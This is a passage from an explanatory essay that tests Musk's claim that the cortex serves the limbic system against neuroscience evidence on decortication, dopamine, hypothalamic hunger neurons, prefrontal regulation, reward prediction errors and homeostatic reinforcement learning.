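Even with an agreed list of limbic structures, the limbic system would overlap with the cortex. The cingulate gyrus is cortex, and the hippocampus is an older type of cortex. Many lists also include the orbitofrontal cortex, which is part of the prefrontal cortex, the region people usually associate with judgement and planning. The claim that the cortex serves the limbic system therefore treats overlapping parts of the brain as if they were separate.

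The overlap matters beyond labels because the overlapping regions do some of the work that Musk assigns to the limbic side. Rolls's research on taste provides an example. In monkeys and people, neurons in the primary taste cortex respond to what a taste is and how strong it is, whether or not the animal wants more. Signals then pass to the orbitofrontal cortex, where neurons respond to how rewarding the taste is at that moment. Once a monkey has eaten as much of a food as it wants, these neurons stop responding to it. In people, activity in the same region rises and falls with how pleasant they say a taste or touch is.

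Signals about the body's needs still matter, because they make food less attractive to an animal that is full. But part of the cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex, represents how pleasant the food would be, so the cortex does more than work out how to satisfy wants that arise in deeper structures. Rolls reports that much of the primate orbitofrontal cortex may have no counterpart in rats, and that in primates it has taken over a good deal of the amygdala's role in emotion. Some of the brain's newest tissue therefore deals with what is worth having, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the triune model.

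The cortex also influences the structures below it. Steffen and colleagues describe a proposal by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and W. Kyle Simmons, in which regions of the cingulate, orbitofrontal and insular cortex predict what the body is about to need. These regions send their predictions through the amygdala, hypothalamus and other structures to adjust hormones and the internal organs in advance. On this account, the cortex helps to set the bodily state that a person then feels as an impulse. This is a theory of brain organization that Steffen and colleagues adopt as part of a larger proposal of their own, so it deserves less confidence than the anatomical overlap. If it is right, Musk's account, in which impulses go up and solutions come back, leaves out much of what happens.

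### What the critics would keep

Neurologists and psychiatrists still use the term "limbic system" regularly, so Steffen and colleagues go too far in saying that it is no longer a common term for describing how the brain works. Some have also tried to repair the concept. Rajmohan and Mohandas (2007), in *The limbic system*, admit that it lacks empirical proof but find it useful for explaining various brain functions. Catani, Dell'Acqua and Thiebaut de Schotten (2013) go further in *A revised limbic system model for memory, emotion and behaviour*, replacing the single system with three networks: one for memory and navigation, one that combines emotion and bodily sensations with knowledge and behaviour, and one for thinking about oneself and one's past. They say that the networks share several hubs in the cortex, and that the model makes sense of disorders that doctors have long called limbic.

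The networks that Catani and colleagues describe may well be useful to a neurologist whose patient has both memory loss and outbursts of temper. They give little support to Musk's analogy, which depends on a simple part of the brain that has needs and a clever part that works for it, because the networks run through both parts.

LeDoux's position gives Musk some support. He rejects the limbic system as an account of which structures produce emotion, but he thinks MacLean was right that emotions involve relatively primitive circuits that mammals have kept throughout their evolution. He also thinks cognition may use other circuits that can work fairly independently of the emotional ones, at least some of the time. His objection is to the assumption that all the emotional circuits form a single system.

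LeDoux's research on fear illustrates his alternative to the limbic system theory. An experimenter plays a tone to a rat and then gives its feet an electric shock. After a few pairings, and often after just one, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and changes its heart rate and blood pressure. Signals about the tone reach the amygdala both directly from the thalamus and by a longer route through the auditory cortex, and for a simple tone either route is enough. From the amygdala, signals go to parts of the brainstem that produce the freezing and the other bodily responses. To fear the chamber where the shocks took place, the rat also needs its hippocampus. LeDoux points out that nobody could have predicted these pathways from the theory that emotion belongs to the limbic system; researchers had to trace them one at a time.

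According to Brain Science Podcast's *Does the Limbic System Exist?*, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp made extensive use of the triune brain in his 1998 book *Affective Neuroscience*. But the core of his theory is a list of seven emotional systems, which he wrote in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC (the distress of a young animal that has lost its mother) and PLAY. He held that all mammals have these systems and that each depends on inherited circuits beneath the cortex, many of them in the hypothalamus and brainstem. SEEKING, the most general, is an urge to explore and search that an animal can draw on when it is hungry, thirsty or cold. These circuits need not form a separate layer or have evolved before the cortex, so Panksepp's list could be right even though MacLean's account of how the brain evolved is wrong.

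Panksepp and LeDoux disagreed about which brain circuits produce feelings. Panksepp thought that the deep circuits generate raw emotional feelings, partly because animals show emotional behaviour when these circuits are electrically stimulated, and will work to get the stimulation or to escape it. LeDoux, in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), argues that people inherited a "defensive survival circuit", which detects threats and starts protective behaviour, rather than a fear circuit. He says that cognitive circuits in the cortex produce fear itself.

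Their dispute affects what making the limbic system happy could mean. If Panksepp is right, circuits deep in the brain can produce good and bad feelings without the cortex, and Musk's phrase is close to literally true. If LeDoux is right, those circuits can detect a threat or the lack of one, but being happy or afraid also requires the cortex. A person who eats well and feels content would then be satisfying his cortex at least as much as anything beneath it. Researchers have not settled the question, and doing so would be hard because a rat cannot report how it feels. Both agree that people are born with circuits that push them towards some things and away from others.

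### Musk's premise without the layers

Musk could reasonably answer that he isn't an anatomist and that "limbic system" is shorthand for whatever gives people their drives. His claim that the cortex serves the limbic system would then mean roughly that some mostly innate circuits, many of them in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply drives, and the rest of the brain does much of its work to satisfy them. The case against MacLean doesn't rule this out, because this version doesn't depend on which parts of the brain are older or whether the hippocampus is part of the limbic system. Rolls offers a reason to expect something like this. He argues that genes do better to specify goals, such as sweet tastes and the absence of pain, than to specify actions, because an animal can then learn whatever actions achieve those goals where it lives.

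The revision makes the contrast between the two sides less tidy. The clever side is no longer just intellect that would have nothing to do without the drives, since it includes regions that represent how much things are worth. The simple side may be more like a set of alarms and gauges than a little person who gets angry and has to be cheered up, although Panksepp would have said that it has conscious feelings.

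The repair does not support the step from the brain to a digital layer. The cortex and the circuits beneath it have been changing together since the first vertebrates, and natural selection has had all that time to fit each to the other. A digital layer would be the first new brain added on top of an old one. On MacLean's account, evolution had already added a more intelligent brain twice, and the animals had survived both times, so someone who believed it might reasonably be hopeful about a third. If evolution never added a brain in this way, there is no such record to support that hope.

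The anatomy is consistent with all three ways the innate circuits could get the rest of the brain to work for them. Nerve fibres between the hypothalamus and the cortex could carry signals for learning, orders, or information about how hungry someone is, and a map of the fibres doesn't show which. To find out whether one part can command another, researchers have to interfere with one of them or study people with an injury that affects one.

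## What brain damage and stimulation show about control

Removing part of the brain shows what an animal can do without it, and stimulating a part shows what that part can trigger. Neither shows which part is normally in charge. Similarly, a car won't start with a dead battery, but the battery doesn't choose where the car goes, and a passenger who grabs the wheel can steer it into a ditch without being the driver.

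To show that the limbic system commands the cortex, an experiment would have to show that the limbic system can stop or redirect what the cortex is doing. Supporting Musk's phrase about the dumb thing controlling the smart thing would take more evidence, because the phrase also implies that the cortex has much less power over the limbic system.

### Rats and children without a cortex

*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) summarizes decades of research on rats whose cortex was surgically removed. These rats can live for a long time, and after they recover, a casual observer would not notice anything wrong with them in their cage. They groom, climb, swim, eat and defend themselves. Both sexes can mate with normal partners, although they leave out some of the usual steps and perform others badly. Females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise pups to maturity. Rats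 without a cortex do as well as intact rats on a number of learning tests, but they lose some skilled movements.

Rats without a cortex also play. Young rats wrestle, and a bout often ends in a pin, with one rat on its back and the other standing over it. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, found about half as many pins as usual when both rats lacked a cortex. But they played as vigorously as normal rats and invited each other to play just as often.

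Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992) had already found a likely reason for the missing pins in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*. Young rats without a cortex attacked and defended as often as intact rats, but they defended themselves in the adult style, which less often leaves a rat on its back. Intact rats adopt the same style as they mature, so the difference shrinks with age. The cortex apparently restrains a young rat's defences, which prolongs the wrestling. In a later review, *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain*, Pellis, Pellis and Bell (2010) conclude that circuits beneath the cortex supply the motivation to play, while the cortex adjusts the play to the rat's age and circumstances.

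Panksepp once had sixteen graduate students watch pairs of rats for half an hour and say which animal in each pair had no cortex. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, a review for clinicians, twelve of them chose wrongly, usually because the rat without a cortex seemed more engaged and curious. Random guessing would produce about eight wrong answers on average, though sixteen students is a small sample.

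These studies are good evidence that a rat's basic drives don't originate in its cortex. They also make the cortex look less necessary for satisfying those drives, though a caged rat has food within reach and no predators to avoid. Because these rats had no cortex, the studies can't show that deeper circuits control it.

The human evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing at birth and fluid fills the space. A stroke in the womb is one possible cause. The loss is seldom complete, and Merker notes that some cortex may survive at the back and along the midline, although it may not work. Science News reports that the children he met were missing roughly 80 per cent of the brain.

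Merker joined an internet group for the parents and carers of such children and read more than 26,000 of their emails. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families on a trip to Disney World. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account of watching the children, who were aged from ten months to five years, and filming four hours of video. In a description quoted in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, he says they smiled and laughed with pleasure, and fussed, arched their backs and cried when they disliked something. He thought these reactions fitted what was happening around them.

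The evidence is modest because it comes from a few children, observed mostly by people who love them. Merker also draws on a 1999 study by the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues, who assessed four such children and judged all of them conscious by the usual neurological criteria. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, replies that the brainstem may be enough to keep someone awake without giving them any experience. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* goes further and argues that people need a cortex to feel anything and that Merker reads too much into behaviour.

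Whatever the children feel, they can express likes and dislikes with very little cortex, but they are much less able to act on them. Their families have to work out what is wrong and fix it, which is roughly the job that Musk gives the cortex.

### Mice that register hunger but do not eat

Dopamine is a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release in the striatum and elsewhere. It is best known for its role in learning from reward, but an animal that has never been able to make it has a more immediate problem than impaired learning.

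Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, disabled a gene that mice need to make dopamine, then restored it only in the cells that turn dopamine into a related chemical, noradrenaline. A few weeks after birth, the mice became sluggish and stopped feeding. *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (Palmiter, 2008) reports that they starve by four weeks of age. But within minutes of an injection of L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, they moved and ate more than normal mice. The effect lasts about ten hours, and with regular injections the mice grew almost normally. Their feeding circuits had therefore developed, but seemed unable to work without dopamine.

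The brain and body of a mouse without dopamine can evidently detect a shortage of sugar and respond to it internally, but the shortage does not make the mouse eat. Hnasko, Szczypka and colleagues (2004) tested this in *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* by injecting mice with insulin, which lowers blood sugar. Normal mice ate more, and two hours later their blood sugar had fallen by only 11 per cent. The mice without dopamine did not eat more, and theirs fell by 45 per cent. The researchers also gave a drug that prevents cells from using sugar. Both groups responded by raising their blood sugar, but only the normal mice ate more.

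Hnasko and colleagues then used a virus to restore dopamine production in the central part of the striatum. The treated mice fed themselves without L-dopa and ate as much as normal mice after an 18-hour fast, but they still did not respond to the insulin or the drug. Hunger after a missed meal and hunger from a sudden fall in blood sugar may therefore depend on dopamine in different places, so "hunger" is probably not a single signal.

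According to *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson’s Disease*, dopamine-deficient mice still strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. Many researchers infer that dopamine is needed for wanting food but not for liking it.

Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017), in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, later filmed the mice one and three days after their last dose of L-dopa. Because the mice have trouble with hard pellets, the researchers gave them a soft gel. The mice went to eat about as often as normal mice and for about as long, but they took in less. The researchers concluded that the mice had not lost the motivation to eat. Some of the starvation in earlier experiments may therefore have been due to difficulty chewing and swallowing.

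Fujita and colleagues also gave mice haloperidol, which blocks the effects of dopamine. After the drug, normal mice ate nothing in the three hours of filming, while the dopamine-deficient mice ate much as before. A mouse that grows up without dopamine may develop another way to get to food, so its behaviour is an imperfect guide to what dopamine does in a normal brain.

### People who can think but rarely begin

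In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, mainly in the globus pallidus. The patients had normal intelligence and little or no trouble moving. They did almost nothing when left alone, but became active when somebody prompted them. Two of them also had repetitive habits that resembled compulsions, so they had not lost every urge to act.

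In 1988 Michel Habib and Michel Poncet reported similar patients, who had lost much of their interest and emotion along with their drive after small strokes in the striatum. In 2006 Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois called the inability to get started an "auto-activation deficit" and classed it as the most severe of three forms of apathy. They proposed that the basal ganglia normally help relevant signals stand out, so that the frontal cortex can select an action and begin it. When that help fails, a signal from inside may be too weak to start an action, but a direct question from someone else can still be strong enough.

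Like a chatbot, these patients had plenty of ability but waited for a prompt, which seems to fit Musk's idea that humans could be a "source of will" for machines. But the damage was not in the hypothalamus, and the basal ganglia receive signals from nearly all of the cortex as well as from deeper structures. The patients may still have had drives and thoughts that were only weakly connected to action. Levy and Dubois also traced other forms of apathy to damage in the prefrontal cortex itself, which suggests that the will to act doesn't come from the deeper structures alone.

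### Eight hundred neurons

A small population of neurons in the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons after a protein they make, strongly affects hunger. *Re SMTM*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, reports that a hormone from an empty stomach excites them, and hormones from a full gut and from body fat inhibit them. Their signals to areas of the brainstem let a starving animal tolerate more pain and spend less energy keeping warm.

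In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) gave AGRP neurons in mice a light-sensitive protein so that light would activate them. Activating only 800 of these neurons made the mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice ate more when the researchers activated more neurons or stimulated them faster or for longer. They had no training or earlier exposure to the light, and they ate rather than drank.

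In *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions*, mice with the light-sensitive protein ate much more within 20 minutes, at a time of day when mice normally rest. Mice without the protein did not respond to the light, so light alone did not cause the eating. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, stimulation increased feeding even in mice that could eat as much as they liked beforehand, so the mice do not have to be short of food.

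This is the best experimental support for Musk's remark that the dumb thing controls the smart thing. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and stimulating 800 of them can make it go to the food. Other cells in the hypothalamus have comparable effects. *Controlling feeding behavior by chemical or gene-directed targeting in the brain* describes one type that wakes sleeping mice when researchers stimulate it and a nearby area that controls aggression.

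AgRP neurons behave differently in ordinary life, however. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* explains that they become more active as an animal goes without food, and that silencing them can make it stop eating and starve. But when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, they quieten within seconds, often before the first bite, and stay quiet throughout the meal, so their firing can't be triggering each mouthful. The researchers propose that the neurons send a long-lasting chemical signal that keeps promoting eating after they have gone quiet.

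Other signals can also oppose AgRP neurons. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, mice received appetite-suppressing drugs after a five-hour fast, and stimulating their AgRP neurons restored only part of the lost appetite.

There is a more basic reason this doesn't prove that the hypothalamus controls the cortex. Rats without a cortex still eat, so the hypothalamus can presumably produce some feeding without involving the cortex. An experiment in which 800 neurons send a mouse to its food therefore shows that they can direct the mouse, but not how much they change what its cortex was doing.

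Stimulating the cortex also changes behaviour. *Neural bases of freedom and responsibility* notes that electrical stimulation of the motor cortex moves the face or limbs, and that stimulating parts of the prefrontal cortex can change how an animal performs a learning task. If producing an effect were enough to make a region the master, the brain would have dozens of masters. Merker points out, however, that stimulating the midbrain or the region that includes the hypothalamus tends to produce whole, natural-looking behaviours, such as exploring or defending, while stimulation further forward or further back more often produces fragments of behaviour.

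### Rats at a lever

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of fifteen rats and put each rat in a box with a lever that delivered a pulse of current to its brain, lasting up to half a second. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, spent at least three-quarters of their time pressing the lever. One pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. When the researchers turned off the current, the rats soon stopped pressing.

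The rat pressed because pressing had brought on the stimulation before, not because the electrode moved its paw, so this is service by training. Rats whose cortex has been removed still find stimulation of deeper areas rewarding, according to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*.

In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy let hungry rats press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation for a limited time each day. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose so much stimulation that they starved. They worked very hard for a signal that normally accompanies things an animal needs, while neglecting their need for food. A brain can therefore follow its training faithfully and still fail to meet the body's needs.

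### What the cortex sends down

Remembering an unsent tax return may make a person's heart pound. The adrenal medulla, the inner part of a gland above each kidney, contributes to this by releasing adrenaline. To find out which parts of the cortex can influence the adrenal medulla, Dum, Levinthal and Strick (2016), in *Motor, cognitive, and affective areas of the cerebral cortex*, injected the gland with rabies virus, which travels backwards from one neuron to the next.

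In monkeys, the virus reached areas of the cortex involved in movement, thought and emotion. The largest group of connections came from the motor areas of the frontal lobe, perhaps because the body has to prepare the heart as well as the legs before running or fighting. In rats, nearly all the influence came from motor areas. According to Scientific American's *Calling an Illness “Psychosomatic” Doesn’t Mean It’s Imaginary*, the areas behind most of the cognitive control in monkeys seem to be absent in rats. Experiments on rats may therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much a human cortex can affect the body.

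The virus shows that a route exists, but not how strongly the cortex uses it. Other routes lead to areas important for fear. Dampney (2018), in *Emotion and the Cardiovascular System*, describes strong, direct connections from the medial prefrontal cortex to part of the midbrain that produces defensive behaviour and changes in heart rate and breathing. *Effects of Exercise Training on the Autonomic Nervous System* reports that one part of the prefrontal cortex suppresses the hormonal response to stress, while another activates it.

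Removing the cortex gives a rough idea of how much it restrains emotion. *Affect before diagnosis* describes cats that, after losing their cortex, flew into extreme rages at things an intact cat would hardly notice. Damage to the cortex often increases emotionality in people too.

Healthy people can change an emotional response by reappraisal, or thinking differently about its cause. In 2002 Kevin Ochsner and colleagues showed unpleasant photographs to fifteen women in a brain scanner. For some pictures, the women attended to their feelings. For others, they tried to reinterpret the scene, for example by imagining that people crying outside a church were at a wedding rather than a funeral. When they reinterpreted a picture, they reported feeling less bad, and activity rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex and fell in the amygdala.

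The women knew what the experimenters wanted, so their reports may exaggerate the effect, and a scan can't prove that the prefrontal activity calmed the amygdala. Still, the result fits the anatomy and the behaviour of the cats. But it concerns only mild distress at a photograph, and reinterpreting hunger does not remove the need for food.

### Clever people who choose badly

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, overlaps the orbitofrontal region that Rolls studied. People with damage there may do well on intelligence tests but manage their lives disastrously.

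Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues reproduced the problem with a card game in 1994. Players drew 100 cards from four decks, using play money. Two decks paid $100 a card, but they also had occasional large penalties, so ten cards lost $250 on average. The other two paid $50 a card and had smaller penalties, so ten cards gained $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the losing decks.

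In a 1997 follow-up, Bechara and colleagues measured how much players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it, but the patients did not. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly. The researchers concluded that this part of the cortex uses bodily reactions from past experience to guide decisions.

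In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested that patients with ventromedial damage may do badly mainly because they struggle to unlearn a first impression, not because they fail to feel a loss approaching. In the original game, the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to abandon an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses appeared sooner, the patients did about as well as healthy players.

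On either explanation, damage to the cortex left these patients able to reason but less able to use what they had learned about gains and losses. This supports the claim that an intact cortex serves people's drives by result, and it fits Rolls's finding that part of the cortex represents how much things are worth.

### Commands in both directions

Drives can command behavior to some extent. AgRP neurons can trigger eating, and Byrnes proposes that a full bladder triggers an involuntary signal that makes it hard to think about anything else. If he is right, innate circuits can redirect the cortex, or at least attention. But the person still uses experience and intelligence to look for a bathroom, and can sometimes decide to wait until the end of a film.

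The dopamine-deficient mice and the inert patients are weaker evidence that systems beneath the cortex command it. They show that action depends on those systems, but the systems could be necessary without directing what the cortex does, just as a hospital needs a power station that doesn't direct its surgery.

The cortex can also trigger alarm, restrain rage and soften feelings, though it has much less power to abolish basic needs. Musk is right that the brain's simpler circuits influence its more sophisticated ones, but "controls" and "in charge" leave out the cortex's influence on those simpler circuits.

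If the digital layer he proposes stood in the same relation to a person as the cortex does to the drives, it would receive the person's wishes and carry them out, but it could also frighten, calm or excite the person, and so affect which wishes it received.

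## How dopamine ties learning to the body's needs

The rats that starved while pressing a lever had learned from a signal that an electrode produced. If bodily needs can produce a similar signal, the hypothalamus could use it to train the cortex. Dopamine is the signal that neuroscientists have studied most.

On the standard account, when the woman at the desk has not eaten since breakfast, hormones and signals from her gut change the activity of her hypothalamus. Neurons there send fibres to the midbrain, where most of the brain's dopamine neurons lie in two neighbouring areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Some of the hormones also act on the dopamine neurons directly. As a result, an unexpectedly good bowl of noodles produces a bigger burst of dopamine when she is hungry than when she has just eaten. The dopamine reaches the striatum and parts of the cortex, where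 it strengthens connections that were active just before it arrived, making her a little more likely to turn left out of the office the next day.

Researchers have good evidence for much of this chain. The part involving the cortex is the least certain, and it matters most to Musk's argument.

### A light, a lever and a drop of juice

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a light came on, and a monkey that touched a lever got a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual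 when the juice would have come. That was more than a second after the light, and no cue marked the time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when to expect the juice.

Schultz and colleagues report that 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons behaved this way. The neurons responded to a morsel of apple much as they did to juice, but a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts. Their firing rose when the reward was better than the monkey expected, fell when it was worse, and stayed the same when it was as expected. The difference between the reward received and the reward expected is called the reward prediction error.

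In the early 1980s, before the monkey experiments, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a way for artificial systems to learn predictions, based partly on how animals behave. Their method requires an error signal, and the monkeys' neurons turned out to fire in a pattern much like that signal. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* remarks that the close match still impresses newcomers to the field.

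### Calculating the error

In its usual form, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

- *s* is the situation the animal is in, and *s′* is the situation that follows it.
- *r* is the reward it receives in moving from one to the other.
- *V(s)* is the total reward it expects from *s* onwards, and *V(s′)* is the total it expects from *s′* onwards.
- *γ* (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
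- *δ* (delta) is the reward prediction error.

The animal then corrects its expectation by a fraction of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The arrow means the value on the right replaces the old one. The learning rate, *α* (alpha), is also between 0 and 1 and determines how far a single experience changes the expectation.

Suppose that a light comes on and juice follows, with a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and γ equal to 1. No reward follows the juice, so V(s′) is 0. On the first trial the monkey expects nothing, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the monkey's expectation rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the expectation rises to 0.75. On the third trial the error is 0.25.

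The light produces an error too. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so it expects almost nothing just beforehand. When the light appears, the expectation jumps to the level the monkey has learned so far. The table shows both errors for the first three trials and for a fourth in which no juice comes.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | Expectation afterwards |
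|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

As in the recordings, the error moves from the juice to the light and becomes negative when the juice doesn't arrive. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, but dopamine neurons fire slowly even at rest, so they can signal a negative error by slowing down.

The formula also helps with the harder problem of learning which earlier step was a mistake. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later. With the formula, it can learn from each step as it goes. The dead end acquires a low value first, then the corridor leading to it, and eventually the prediction error occurs at the turn itself. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal could choose well by repeating actions that raise dopamine and avoiding those that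 lower it.

Most accounts place this learning in the striatum, where fibres from the cortex and fibres that release dopamine meet on the same neurons. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, dopamine from an unexpected reward strengthens the incoming connections that were active just beforehand. A drop in dopamine is thought to weaken them (*How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?*).

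Schultz and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their model. It requires the brain to represent how long ago the light came on, and they knew almost nothing about how the brain does this. A single number also can't show what kind of reward arrived. They noted that an animal that learned only from that number might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

### Producing the signal artificially

Recordings can show that dopamine rises and falls when an animal learns, but, as *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out, they can't show that dopamine causes the learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested whether it does by producing the dopamine signal themselves (*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, 2013).

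Steinberg and colleagues began with a situation in which animals normally fail to learn. If a rat already knows that a sound predicts sugar water, and an experimenter adds a visual cue to the sound, the rat learns little about the visual cue. The rat already expects the sugar water from the sound, so there is no prediction error. The researchers used rats whose dopamine neurons they could activate with light through an optical fibre. In one group, they activated these neurons for a second whenever a rat received its sugar water in the presence of both cues. If dopamine acts as an error signal, these rats should have learned about the visual cue after all.

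When the researchers later presented the visual cue alone, these rats spent more time at the sugar-water port on the first trial than two control groups did. One control group lacked the protein that makes neurons sensitive to light, and the other received the same stimulation between trials, when it could not reinforce either cue. Over all three test trials, however, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

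In another experiment, the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water, which should produce a negative error. Control rats soon lost interest. When the researchers activated other rats' dopamine neurons as the water arrived, those rats kept going to the port. The next day, without stimulation, they still got there sooner than the control rats, but they no longer spent more time there.

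Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation just made the drink more enjoyable. They gave rats two flavoured sugar solutions that they liked equally and stimulated them while they drank one of the two. The rats did not come to prefer it, which makes it much more likely that the stimulation worked by causing learning. But each stimulation lasted one to three seconds, longer than most natural bursts, so the experiments are better evidence of what dopamine can do than of what it usually does.

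### Why food is worth more to a hungry animal

The error formula takes the reward, r, as given. The designers of AlphaGo could decide for themselves what to reward, but a brain has to work out its own rewards from the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a rule for this. They define a drive, D, as the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state, or set point. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

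r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point for some measure of stored energy is 100, and a meal adds 20. An animal at 60 is 40 away from the set point, and the meal brings it to within 20, so the reward is 40 − 20 = 20. An animal at 95 is only 5 away, and the same meal takes it to 115, which is 15 too high. The reward is then 5 − 15 = −10, so the animal would have been better off not eating.

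In this simplified version, the meal is worth 20 to an animal at 60 and also to one at 80, although the first is much hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin's full formula avoids this by making large shortages count for more than their share:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each *h* is the current level of something the body regulates, such as sugar or water, and each *h\** is its set point. The fixed numbers *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive rises. If *n* is 4, *m* is 2 and energy is the only need, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. The meal is then worth 40² − 20² = 1,200 to the animal at 60, but only 400 to the animal at 80.

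In the formula, having a second need also lowers the value of meeting the first. If the animal at 60 is equally short of water, the same meal is worth about 613 to it, roughly half as much as before. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

Psychologists have sometimes defined reward as whatever animals seek, and then said that animals seek it because it is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin wanted to avoid this circular reasoning by defining reward using things a physiologist can measure. Their approach also answers the worry raised by the man on a diet, that anything he did seemed to count as serving some drive. If the set points are fixed in advance, an animal that kept moving away from them would be evidence against the theory.

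Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, under their definition of reward, an animal that gets as much reward as possible will keep its body as close as possible to the set points over time. The proof requires the animal to value earlier rewards more than later ones. Otherwise, its total reward would depend only on the state of its body at the beginning and end. It could starve for three weeks and then eat until it recovered without reducing that total, because the rewards of the meals would exactly cancel the punishments of starving. When earlier rewards count for more, the animal does better to reduce its needs early.

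This is a mathematical version of the claim that training can produce service by result. A learner that pursued only reward and knew nothing about the body would still end up looking after it. It would even learn to act before a need arose. In one experiment that the theory explains, animals received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. At first the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

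But people often eat dessert when they are already full, which may seem to contradict the claim that food becomes punishing as soon as the body has enough. Keramati and Gutkin answer that digestion takes too long for the brain to wait for food's actual effect, so it estimates the effect from taste and smell. They suggest that saccharin is attractive because its sweetness leads the brain to expect energy that saccharin doesn't provide.

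They support this with an older experiment in which thirsty animals pecked at a key for water. The animals learned to use a new key if it delivered water to their mouths, but not if it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. The mouth was apparently important for learning, but satisfying their thirst depended on the total amount of water they received by either route. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable therefore holds only if the brain's estimates are correct on average. When they are not, an animal can learn to work for something it doesn't need, or fail to learn about something it does need.

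A set point makes more sense for hunger and thirst than for curiosity or the need for company. Other innate circuits probably supply training signals for needs like curiosity and company, so Keramati and Gutkin's rule may describe only part of what the brain finds rewarding.

### A sudden taste for salt

If need determines reward, it should also change the dopamine signal. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the lower front part of the striatum. The rats released less dopamine for whichever one they had just filled up on, and after filling up on food, they released more for the sugar solution. When they were hungry again, the earlier pattern returned.

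Salt allows a cleaner test because laboratory animals almost never run short of it, so researchers can create a need that an animal has never felt before. In 2016 Jackson Cone and colleagues put a strong salt solution into the mouths of rats and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The taste raised dopamine when the rats were short of sodium, even if they had never tasted salt in that condition. But a cue that predicted the salt raised dopamine only after a good deal of training while the rats were short of sodium. After that training, the response to the cue also depended on whether the rats were short of sodium at the time.

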